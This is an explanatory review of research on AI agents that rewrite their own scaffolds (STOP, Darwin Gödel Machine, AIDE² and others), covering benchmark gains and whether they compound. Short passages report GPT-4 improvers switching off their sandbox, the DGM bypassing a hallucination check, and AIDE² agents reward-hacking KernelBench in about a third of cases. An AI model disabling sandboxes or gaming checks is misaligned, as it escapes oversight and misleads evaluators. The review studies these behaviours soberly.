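The main practice task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks out some positions in a string of ten bits, and the string's label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. If the hidden positions are 2, 3 and 5, for example, the string 0110100011 has the label 1. Some of the example labels are wrong, but the program must still predict the correct labels of new strings.

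With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61% on this task. The average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement and then levelled off. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell. Only 12% of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%.

GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas but faulty code. Some of its improvers changed random pieces of text, which did little harm to a short solution but could ruin the improver's own longer code. In other runs, most of the proposed changes made things worse, so STOP selected an improver that returned every program unchanged. That improver couldn't improve itself either, so those runs made no further progress.

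Zelikman and colleagues then took a successful GPT-4 improver, produced by four rounds on the parity task, and tried it unchanged on five other problems.

| Problem | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut (dividing a network in two) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| String grid distance (a programming-contest puzzle) | 44.3% | 56.7% |
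| Modified quadratic assignment (placing facilities) | 20.6% | 22.1% |

This is better evidence of recursion than a higher score on the parity task would be, because the improver had become better at improving programs in general. The size of the benefit varied greatly, however.

GPT-4's improvements were mostly well-known search methods. One improver kept the three best solutions and alternated between refining them and trying something new. Others used genetic algorithms, or improved a program one function at a time. The training data for the version of GPT-4 in the experiments ended in 2021, before researchers published most of the scaffolds that use these methods with language models, so it had found some useful designs independently. Zelikman and colleagues did not think its scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

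GPT-4 also sometimes proposed improvers that switched off the sandbox, which restricts what a program can do while it runs. This happened in 0.42% of 10,000 proposals. The model's comments usually gave efficiency as the reason. A warning in the code did not reduce the rate.

Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. STOP also needs a lot of computation, because to test one improver it must let that improver test many programs of its own. If an improver compares ten candidate improvers, and each of these compares ten programs on five tasks, a single round needs 500 program tests. This was practical for small puzzles that a computer could score quickly, but would need much more computing time for tasks that take an hour each.

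### From mathematical proof to testing

A program wouldn't need all these tests if it could prove in advance that an edit would help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a program, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the change would help.

Nobody can prove this about most edits to an AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new tool for running tests. It sounds useful, but it might confuse an agent working on software with a different test setup. Whether the tool helps depends on the model and the task, so the only practical way to find out is to try it. (These are not the Zhang and Hu who developed ACE.)

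Gödel Agent, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the idea of a program that can rewrite itself but doesn't require a proof. Ren, Chen and colleagues explain that it uses monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs. The agent that repaired the export button could replace its search tool this way halfway through the job, without restarting. *Live-SWE-Agent* (2025) also changes its scaffold as it repairs software, mainly by creating new tools.

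Gödel Agent can change its editing procedure as well as its tools. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with later systems that can do the same. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the tasks such an agent practises on may not require the skills it needs to edit itself. An agent that gets better at reading comprehension, for instance, may not get better at writing Python.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

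The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) avoids this mismatch by practising on coding tasks. Editing its own code is also a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues expect an agent that gets better at one to get better at the other. The DGM starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It keeps every usable version in an archive and repeats these steps:

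1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent study the logs of one of its attempts at a benchmark task and propose one general improvement to its own code.
3. Have the parent make that change, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on ten tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On SWE-bench, test the strongest agents on a further 140.
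5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The fifth step lets the DGM recover from bad edits. The DGM's best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits. It also powered the agents in the SWE-bench tests, while OpenAI's o3-mini powered them on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%.

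Many of the changes were ordinary improvements. The editing tool could at first only show or replace a whole file, but a later version could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. Another change made the agent try again if its repair was empty or altered only the tests. The DGM also had agents make several attempts and use a model to choose the best, which is test-time scaling. The higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the original, so part of the gain came from using more computation on each task.

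The starting agent was deliberately simple, which left a lot of room for improvement. OpenHands, a scaffold built by human developers, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. The DGM had therefore caught up with a good human design but not overtaken it. On Polyglot, the DGM beat Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark for about a year.

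### How much self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a 50-task sample, so they differ from those on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
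| Always edits the latest agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for recursion. In this version, the original agent edits all the others but never becomes a better editor. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full DGM gained 30. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

The difference on Polyglot is probably not due to chance, because three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But on SWE-bench, a full run cost about $22,000 and a run without self-modification cost about $10,000, so some of the 11-point difference may have come from the extra computation.

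The share of new agents that still worked is a more direct sign of better editing. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the full DGM's new agents could edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. The share was also 32.5% when agents modified themselves but the DGM always edited its latest version. Self-modification therefore seems to have helped only when combined with the archive, perhaps because a bad edit damages the agent that makes the next one.

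The DGM can't change how it maintains the archive or chooses parents. It favours high-scoring agents as parents, although they may not have the best descendants. Ren, Chen and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this problem by considering how all of an agent's descendants perform.

There is good evidence that some of the improvements were general. The agent that the DGM developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent it had developed on Polyglot itself. The improvements also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved agent scored 59.5%.

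The Polyglot agent transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent. On Polyglot, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the gains apply to other models, but increases of just over one point are weak support. A simpler explanation is that most of the edits fixed problems that o3-mini had with the original scaffold but the Claude models did not.

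The model that suggested improvements could also see the benchmark's private tests for the task it was studying, so an agent could have stored answers in its own code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and edits, and the transfer to other benchmarks suggests that it wasn't the main source of the gains. In a separate experiment on hallucination, however, the DGM bypassed the check it was supposed to satisfy, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese review of self-improving systems.

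### Hyperagents

The DGM depends on a fixed procedure for turning an agent's logs into instructions for the next edit. A second program could improve that procedure, but it would itself be fixed, so improving it would require a third, and so on. *Hyperagents* (2026) avoids this by combining two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. For example, if the meta agent has no record of which edits have failed, it can create one and use it in the next round.

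This matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at judging scientific papers doesn't automatically get better at rewriting code, so the DGM's main assumption no longer holds. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the original DGM scored close to zero on non-coding tasks unless people adapted it by hand.

The new system, DGM-Hyperagents, learned to predict whether an AI conference would accept a paper. Its test score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing system that doesn't change. Guessing would score well above zero, so the starting agent presumably wasn't giving usable answers. An early part of the gain may have come from simply fixing that, so beating the existing system is more impressive than the rise from zero.

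On Polyglot, where the DGM's assumption is reasonable, DGM-Hyperagents only matched the original DGM, so making the editing procedure editable brought no clear advantage in programming. In other fields, it meant that people no longer had to adapt the procedure to each new task. The Decoder also reports that DGM-Hyperagents kept improving over 100 iterations, while versions without self-improvement or without the archive stopped improving.

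### Meta-Harness and Self-Harness

A scaffold can also improve a great deal when a separate agent edits it. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), Lee and colleagues use a coding agent to write new scaffolds for a fixed model. The agent can search the code, scores and full logs of all earlier attempts. Most prompt optimisers provide far less information, between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step.

The full logs are useful because a scaffold's mistakes may have no effect until much later. Suppose an agent's memory code drops a file name at step 5, and the agent edits the wrong file at step 40. The final score shows only that the repair failed, but the log contains both events. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the search hardly improved on the original scaffold when the optimiser saw only scores or short summaries.

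*Meta-Harness* covers text classification, mathematics and coding. On text classification, the scaffolds it found were more accurate than ACE, the method that builds up notes from experience. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) points out that they also used less context. For *HERO* (2026), a different team ran the same kind of search on four other benchmarks, with GPT-5 writing three candidate scaffolds per round. Each search used up its budget in four to 11 rounds.

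*Meta-Harness* doesn't pass the test for recursion, because the coding agent that writes the scaffolds is a separate program, such as Claude Code, and doesn't change as the scaffolds improve. Keeping the two separate still has a practical advantage, since a small model may be able to use a better scaffold that it couldn't write itself.

*Self-Harness* (2026), from June, uses the same model both to do the tasks and to propose the edits. Each round has three stages:

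1. **Find weaknesses.** The system runs the current scaffold on a set of tasks and groups failures that have similar causes.
2. **Propose edits.** The model suggests several small changes to the scaffold, each aimed at one cause of failure.
3. **Test for regressions.** The system tests each change on held-out tasks and accepts it only if it improves performance without causing unacceptable losses elsewhere.

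Suppose a coding agent fails 12 of 60 repairs, and in five of those failures it stopped without running the website's tests. The model might propose a rule that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish. If this fixes four of the five but makes the agent run out of time on a repair that used to work, the last stage can reject the edit even though the total score rose. The model could then try a version with a time limit.

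Shah and Kathrotia list some changes that models made this way. One detects when an agent is repeating the same command and breaks the loop. Another keeps the computer's record of where to find installed programs, so the agent doesn't lose access to them between commands. Changes like these fix particular faults, and because each edit is small, it's easier to see which one helped.

*Self-Harness* is closer to recursion than *Meta-Harness* because the model edits the scaffold it works in. However, edits that reduce loops and lost programs in ordinary tasks don't necessarily make the model better at proposing edits. The held-out tasks also help decide which edits are kept, so measuring the final gain fairly would require new tasks.

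### AIDE²

AIDE² applies the same approach to an agent that does machine-learning research. Weco AI announced it in July 2026, and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues later published a paper about it, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). They all work at Weco, so the results are self-reported.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent called AIDE tries to improve programs such as machine-learning code. The outer loop proposes changes to AIDE's own code, tests each modified agent and keeps the best. The agents can see one set of scores while they work, but the outer loop selects them using a second, hidden set, so a trick that raises only the visible scores doesn't help an agent get selected.

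Over eight days, AIDE² found seven successive improvements without human help. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a consultancy's account of the July announcement, the outer loop used Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agents used the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The loop took 100 steps and rejected about 90% of the proposed changes. Each test had a fixed dollar budget, an advantage over the DGM's experiments because a modified agent couldn't win simply by spending more.

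One of the best agents, AIDE85, used prompts one-sixteenth as long as the originals and used what this saved to search for longer. It also had a new rule for deciding when to keep refining a solution and when to go back and try another. On four held-out benchmarks, the strongest agent matched or beat Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had been improving for two years. That is a harder baseline than the DGM's simple starting agent, though Weco built both of the agents it compared and ran the tests.

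AIDE² also reduced reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended task. Noqta reports that the rate fell from 63% to 34% on KernelBench, a test of writing fast routines for graphics chips. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review that summarises the later paper, gives a fall from 55% to 32%. In both accounts, the final agent still hacked the reward in about a third of cases.

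Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version becomes the one that the next round edits. But better agents can speed up further improvement only if they also do the editing. Noqta reports that Weco tested this by giving an improved agent, AIDE47, control of the outer loop. With AIDE47 in control, the best results came after about 20 steps instead of about 40, but they were not significantly better than before.

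If the difference in speed is real, AIDE47 was a more efficient improver, though it stopped finding improvements at about the same level of performance. Weco places the system at Level 1 ("Net Positive") on its own scale, not Level 2 ("Ignition"), which requires an improved agent to be a better improver. The company also says it doesn't think the current system is close to an intelligence explosion.

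### Editors, judges and costs

The systems differ mainly in how much of the improvement process they can change.

| System | What the system may edit | Who proposes the edit | What judges the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | The current improver | Average score on practice tasks |
| Gödel Agent | Its own running code, including the editing procedure | The agent itself | Results on its tasks |
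| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent, but not the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents | The parent agent | Coding benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The current meta agent | Benchmark for the chosen task |
| Meta-Harness | Another model's scaffold | A separate coding agent | Scores on search tasks |
| Self-Harness | The model's own scaffold | The same model | Gains without unacceptable regressions |
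| AIDE² | The research agent | The agent in the outer loop | Hidden scores |

Human developers supply the tasks and the scoring method in all seven systems. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the grading code and logs where the agent can read but not change them, since an agent that can edit its own grader can raise its score without improving. A fixed grader also limits the recursion, because the system can only get better at what people have chosen to measure.

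For the four systems with comparable before-and-after results, the main scores and the size of the runs were:

| System and test | Start | End | Length or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP, 3-SAT | 21.2% | 75.1% | 4 rounds on the parity task |
| DGM, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80 iterations, about 2 weeks and $22,000 |
| DGM, full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 80 iterations, about $5 per 60-task test |
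| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 100 iterations |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 100 iterations |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 | 100 iterations |
| AIDE², reward hacking on KernelBench (lower is better) | 63% | 34% | 100 steps in 8 days |

For robot rewards, the agent writes the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the systems used different tests, models and starting agents.

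The DGM produced a new agent about every four hours on SWE-bench, and testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. AIDE² completed a step in just under two hours but rejected most of its edits, so it kept an improvement only about once every 27 hours.

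## Do the gains from self-rewriting scaffolds compound or level off?

The gains from self-rewriting scaffolds have mostly levelled off, often after a few rounds. Some of the improvements carry over to new tasks and new models, so not all of them come from overfitting. But a scaffold can become permanently better without improving itself any faster, and most experiments measure only how well the scaffold performs.

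### A test for compounding

Gains compound if later versions of a system find larger improvements per unit of budget than the first version did. Suppose a coding agent's first round of edits raises its score by 10 points, and each later round adds 60% as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 and 1.3 points. The total is 23 points after five rounds and can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25. If each round instead added 20% more than the one before, the first five gains would be 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 points, or 74 in total. The first round adds 10 points in both cases, so one round is not enough to tell whether gains will compound or level off.

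A benchmark can't record growing gains for long, because scores stop at 100%. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove more generally that if quality has a maximum, the gains from repeated revision can't add up to more than the distance to it, so they must shrink towards zero. A flattening score may therefore mean only that the agent is running out of tasks to solve.

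Measuring the work each improvement takes avoids this problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "positive recursive gain" for cases where a successor makes a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same work. Suppose version 1 of an agent needs 100 test runs to raise a simple scaffold's score from 40% to 50%, version 2 needs 80 and version 3 needs 64. Each version needs a fifth fewer runs than the last, so the gains are compounding even though the improvement is the same size. If versions 4 and 5 also need 64 runs, the agent has stopped getting better at improving the scaffold.

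In this test, every version must start from the same simple scaffold, because a scaffold that has been through several rounds has fewer easy faults left to fix. As in Burtsev's model, a system can get better at making improvements and still progress more slowly because its remaining problems are harder.

### Evolution compared with repeated attempts

A search for a better scaffold attempts the same tasks many times, and repeated attempts raise scores by themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore compared scaffold evolution with simpler ways of spending the same budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The starting scaffold had one tool, for running shell commands. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task:

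- In parallel sampling, the model makes five separate attempts, and one of them becomes the final answer.
- In sequential refinement, the model makes its attempts in turn and reads a summary of the previous one each time.
- In scaffold evolution, the model attempts every task once per round and then edits a single scaffold that all the tasks share. The algorithm was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE).
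- In task-by-task editing, which Wang and colleagues call "harness scaling", the model edits a separate scaffold for each task.

The table gives average success rates for the three models over two runs.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
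| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Task-by-task editing | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the model had to judge its own work. Parallel sampling gained four points, while evolution scored slightly below a single attempt with the original scaffold, mostly because GPT-5.4 lost nearly six points. Evolution helped Opus and GPT-5.4 Mini a little, though less than parallel sampling did.

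The results with tests are harder to interpret because the tests give parallel sampling an advantage. Wang and colleagues report main scores of 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for evolution. For sampling, the tests identify a correct answer whenever any of the five attempts is correct, whereas evolution's score is for single attempts. Someone fixing a real bug rarely has tests that can do this. If evolution also gets credit for any success in five attempts, it scores 79.0%, and most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-5.4 Mini. With GPT-5.4, evolution was two points ahead.

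Evolution could still be more worthwhile than parallel sampling if the evolved scaffold improved results on new tasks, because a developer would only have to evolve it once, while parallel sampling needs five attempts at every task. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, using 10 more to choose the best version, and measuring it on the other 34. The average success rate on these held-out tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved scaffold. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 1.4. This is cleaner evidence against evolution than the comparison with an oracle, because both scaffolds had one attempt at each task and the search had used none of these tasks.

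The experiment was small, however. It used one evolution algorithm, without the component that searches elsewhere for ready-made scaffolds. It ran for five rounds, compared with 80 for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and 100 for AIDE². With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success raises the score by about 1.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little room for a scaffold to improve results. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve, and developers may already have trained the models on similar work. The result is good evidence that a short search doesn't produce a large general gain on command-line tasks, but much weaker evidence about a long search or about work that depends more on the scaffold.

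### Adaptation to a single game

Wang and colleagues found large gains from the same kind of editing on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. They started with VISTA, a scaffold another team had built for visual games, and switched off its ability to update its own memory. The model then had 2,000 actions to improve its score on a game. In one condition the scaffold stayed fixed, and in the others the model could edit parts of it while playing. The scores are averages over the 25 public games.

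| What the model could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and other code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The models wrote tools for comparing two images of the game, recording which states led to which, and marking routes. On one game, full editing raised Terra's score from 11.8 to 100. Extra actions can't explain these gains, since every condition had the same action limit.

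But the model adapted its scaffold to each game while playing it, and the result was its best score on that game. Wang and colleagues weren't trying to produce a reusable scaffold, so they didn't test whether a tool from one game helps with the next, or whether the model gets better at making tools. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown gains compounding across games.

The contrast with Terminal-Bench suggests that this kind of editing is useful for tasks like the games, which are unfamiliar, leave plenty of room for improvement, and give the model detailed feedback as it plays. The gains were smaller on five other games and simulators from the EdgeBench benchmark, where Opus 4.8 rose from 48.3 to 54.7 over 12 hours and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8. Research is also unfamiliar and difficult, but an experiment that takes a week gives feedback much less often than a game does.

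### Gains that carry over to new tasks

Restricting the search can make an evolved scaffold more useful on other tasks. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) evolved a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks, then tested it on 40 new legal tasks and three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Scaffold | Legal tasks in the search | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
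|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Evolved without restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Evolved with RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search did best on its own tasks but gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks. Xia and colleagues also tried four earlier methods, and two scored below the original scaffold on those benchmarks. One was AHE, the algorithm that failed to generalise on Terminal-Bench.

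RRSI (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement) limits what each round can change and keep. Proposals contain fewer edits as the search goes on, so it is easier to see which edit helped. A separate model call rejects any proposal that contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The search records failed ideas to avoid repeating them, and it marks parts of the scaffold for deletion if they haven't recently produced a gain.

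An edit that raises the score must also justify its running cost:

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

Here ΔC is the proportional increase in tokens, ΔS is the increase in the score, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. If β₀ is 5% and β₁ is 10% per point (invented values), an edit that adds two points may increase token use by up to 25%. The rule slows the growth in token use but doesn't stop it. The final scaffold used 55% more tokens than the original, and Xia and colleagues accept that this extra computation accounts for part of the gain.

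The gains also shrank on a different benchmark. In a separate search on Terminal-Bench, RRSI raised Opus 4.8's score by 6.0 points on that benchmark and by 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 14.1 and 2.2 points. The SWE-bench Verified gains were therefore about 30% and 16% as large as the Terminal-Bench gains.

Another way to avoid fitting a benchmark is to leave its scores out of the search. Ren, Rong and colleagues do this with ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate). In each generation, a model proposes seven improvements to a coding agent and writes a separate version of the agent for each. It then reads the seven versions, decides which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. ELITE checks that the new agent runs properly but never tests it on benchmark tasks.

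The comparison below used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and began with the same agent each time. The DGM and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, used the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches, but not the other two benchmarks.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
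| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that used test scores gained 27 and 28 points on the tasks they had practised on and almost nothing elsewhere. The DGM's developers found much more transfer when they moved an agent from SWE-bench to Polyglot, possibly because their starting agent was weaker. Basic repairs to a poor set of tools are likely to help with any software.

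ELITE's gains were more general, and it finished ten generations in about five hours, compared with 43 hours for the DGM. When Ren, Rong and colleagues changed ELITE to choose among the seven versions by testing them, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7% but its Polyglot score fell to 62.0%. Overfitting would produce this pattern, though the comparison rests on a single run.

Shah and Kathrotia obtained general gains by editing one module at a time and testing each edit on separate validation tasks. Their deliberately basic starting scaffold stopped after 12 turns and kept every tool result in full, so long files filled the model's context. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it solved only 5% of 40 held-out software repairs. Three attempts per task didn't improve on this, because the context filled up each time. Repeated attempts are therefore a strong alternative to scaffold evolution only when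 the scaffold already works.

The edited modular scaffold solved 40.0% of the repair tasks. A version in which the model rewrote all four modules at once, without validation, solved 42.5%, or one more task, but used 452,000 tokens per task, almost ten times as many. When Shah and Kathrotia moved both scaffolds unchanged to Gemini 4 Argon, the modular version solved 37.5% and the rewrite 30.0%. That difference is three tasks and could be chance. The saving in tokens is more convincing, although the modular search needed 100 runs and the rewrite only 24.

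### Scaffolds that meet a new model

A scaffold evolved for one model can make another model perform worse. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, evolved scaffolds with Claude Opus 5.5 doing the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash proposing the edits. They then ran the evolved scaffolds with Gemini doing the tasks. On professional work, Gemini scored 68.41 with the evolved scaffold and 73.89 with the unevolved one. It also scored lower in the other three fields tested, where the smallest drop was 0.60 points, in text classification.

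Ten more rounds of evolution with Gemini raised the score on professional work to 73.42, still slightly below the unevolved scaffold's starting score. When the optimiser also had a record of the earlier search, the same number of rounds raised it to 84.75. The record groups past edits by the problem they were meant to solve. For each edit, it lists the reason, the predicted and actual results, and the model and tasks involved.

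One coding example shows why this history helps. An earlier search had added a check that stopped the agent from finishing too soon. On a new benchmark, the optimiser with the record kept this check and extended it to test whether a workable solution was also the best one. Without the record, the optimiser made the check stricter, had to repair it twice because the agent could no longer finish, and wrongly concluded that it had introduced the check itself.

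### Evidence about the improver's own progress

The history of a search can be seen as part of the improver, so Yu and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether gains compound. They evolved ten scaffolds independently on Terminal-Bench 2.1, then continued each search on a newer version of the benchmark, once with its history and once without. The average score began at 18.4% and after ten rounds was 19.3% without the history and 21.7% with it. The history helped in nine of the ten pairs.

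The same number of rounds produced a gain of 3.3 points instead of 1.0. Earlier self-improvement had made later self-improvement more productive, which comes close to the "positive recursive gain" in *From Grind to Grasp*. But people designed the record, and the comparison covers only one step. Compounding requires the benefit to grow, or at least to continue, over more generations of the improver.

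Yu and colleagues also ran a longer chain of four successive Gemini models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model, a fresh search started from the unevolved scaffold. The continued search started from the previous model's scaffold and record, except with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no earlier scaffold or record to use.

| Model | Unevolved scaffold | Fresh search | Continued search |
|---|---|---|---|
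| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% |

The advantage of continuing fell from 3.5 points to 1.6 and then to −0.8. Each result comes from one run, and scores above 90% leave little room for a large advantage, so the decline isn't strong evidence that the improver had levelled off. The results show no sign of compounding either. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash in the unevolved scaffold added 52 points, far more than any of the searches did.

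Weco's test of AIDE² measured the improver more directly. The improved agent found its best edits sooner but did not end up significantly further ahead. According to Yu and colleagues, *Hyperagents* reports that improvements to its editing procedure carried over to other fields. Both findings suggest that self-improvement can produce a somewhat better improver, but they don't show that each new improver produces a successor that is better by as much.

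### Why the gains level off

ELITE's round-by-round results show how quickly a search can slow down. In one run, the first accepted update raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added a net 5.0 points, and two of them lowered the score. In another search, which started with mini-SWE-agent and used Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose more gradually, from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. The first update is therefore not always the largest, though the 1.6-point gain from the first update in this search amounts to just one task out of 60.

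Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured a similar slowdown when agents revised their own software repairs without changing the scaffold. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, on a scale where 1 means passing every test. Each gain was a little over 40% of the one before. But the average included tasks the agent had already solved, where no further gain was possible, and the unsolved tasks were the hard ones. The researchers also found that human programmers working before AI tools changed less and less code as a session went on, so some levelling off may be a normal part of editing.

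Overfitting is one cause of the slowdown in scaffold searches. Suppose a model proposes ten edits that have no effect, and random variation shifts each test score by about two points. The best of the ten will score about three points higher than the original on average. Keeping that edit gains nothing, and the next edit must beat a score that was partly luck. RRSI reduces this problem by running the original scaffold several times before the search to measure how much its score varies.

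Scaffolds become harder to edit as they grow more complex. Shah and Kathrotia describe how a new output filter can remove the error message that a new check relies on, so two edits that work separately can fail together. Adding instructions can also fail. In their experiment, a model added an instruction not to finish without a tested change, but unverified finishes on one set of repairs rose from 15% to 30%. A later edit to the code eliminated unverified finishes by blocking the agent from finishing until it had made and tested a change.

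Without reliable tests, a search is limited by how well the model can judge its own work. In Wang and colleagues' parallel sampling, at least one of the five attempts was correct on 82.0% of tasks, but the model scored only 72.3% when it chose among them, because it did not always pick a correct one. Judging an edit to a scaffold is harder, because its effects may appear only across many tasks. ELITE works without task scores, but it still depends on automatic checks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 85.6% to 59.4% without them.

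The fixed model sets a more basic limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare it to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful. For example, a coding agent might write a script that isolates a failing test, then use it to check repairs that it couldn't check before. It can then solve more problems even though its weights stay the same.

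Running more copies of the model doesn't remove the limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents, all using Claude models, on 55 software repairs. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the repairs, and every round included at least one repair that none of the 30 solved. Choosing the best of the agents' answers doesn't help when none of them is correct.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a given model can reach only some maximum quality, whatever scaffold it builds. If so, self-rewriting must eventually level off, and only a change to the model itself could raise the maximum. They can't say how far away that maximum is, but they propose an experiment to find out, which they haven't yet run. It would keep one model fixed and add abilities to its scaffold in stages. The agent would start without tools, then run tests, then search the code, and finally write tools and keep them.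 At each stage, they would measure how many tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the number keeps rising, the scaffold is still extending what the model can do.

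## Can gains made by a scaffold be trained back into the model?

Developers can train the gains from a scaffold into a model's weights. In some experiments from 2026, the trained model did better in a plain scaffold than the original model had done in an elaborate one. This training can get past the limit imposed by fixed weights, but it makes each cycle of improvement longer. It is much less clear whether repeated cycles can keep producing large gains, because few experiments have completed more than one.

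### From a solved task to a stronger model

Suppose a coding agent solves 20 of 100 repairs in a plain scaffold and 30 in a better one that reminds it to run the tests before it finishes. The longer loop would then have four steps:

1. The agent attempts thousands of other repairs in the better scaffold, and tests show which attempts succeeded.
2. A program keeps the logs of the successful attempts and removes anything specific to the scaffold, such as the reminders.
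3. A short fine-tuning run makes the actions in these logs more likely, so the model starts running the tests without a reminder.
4. The trained model edits the scaffold, and the loop begins again.

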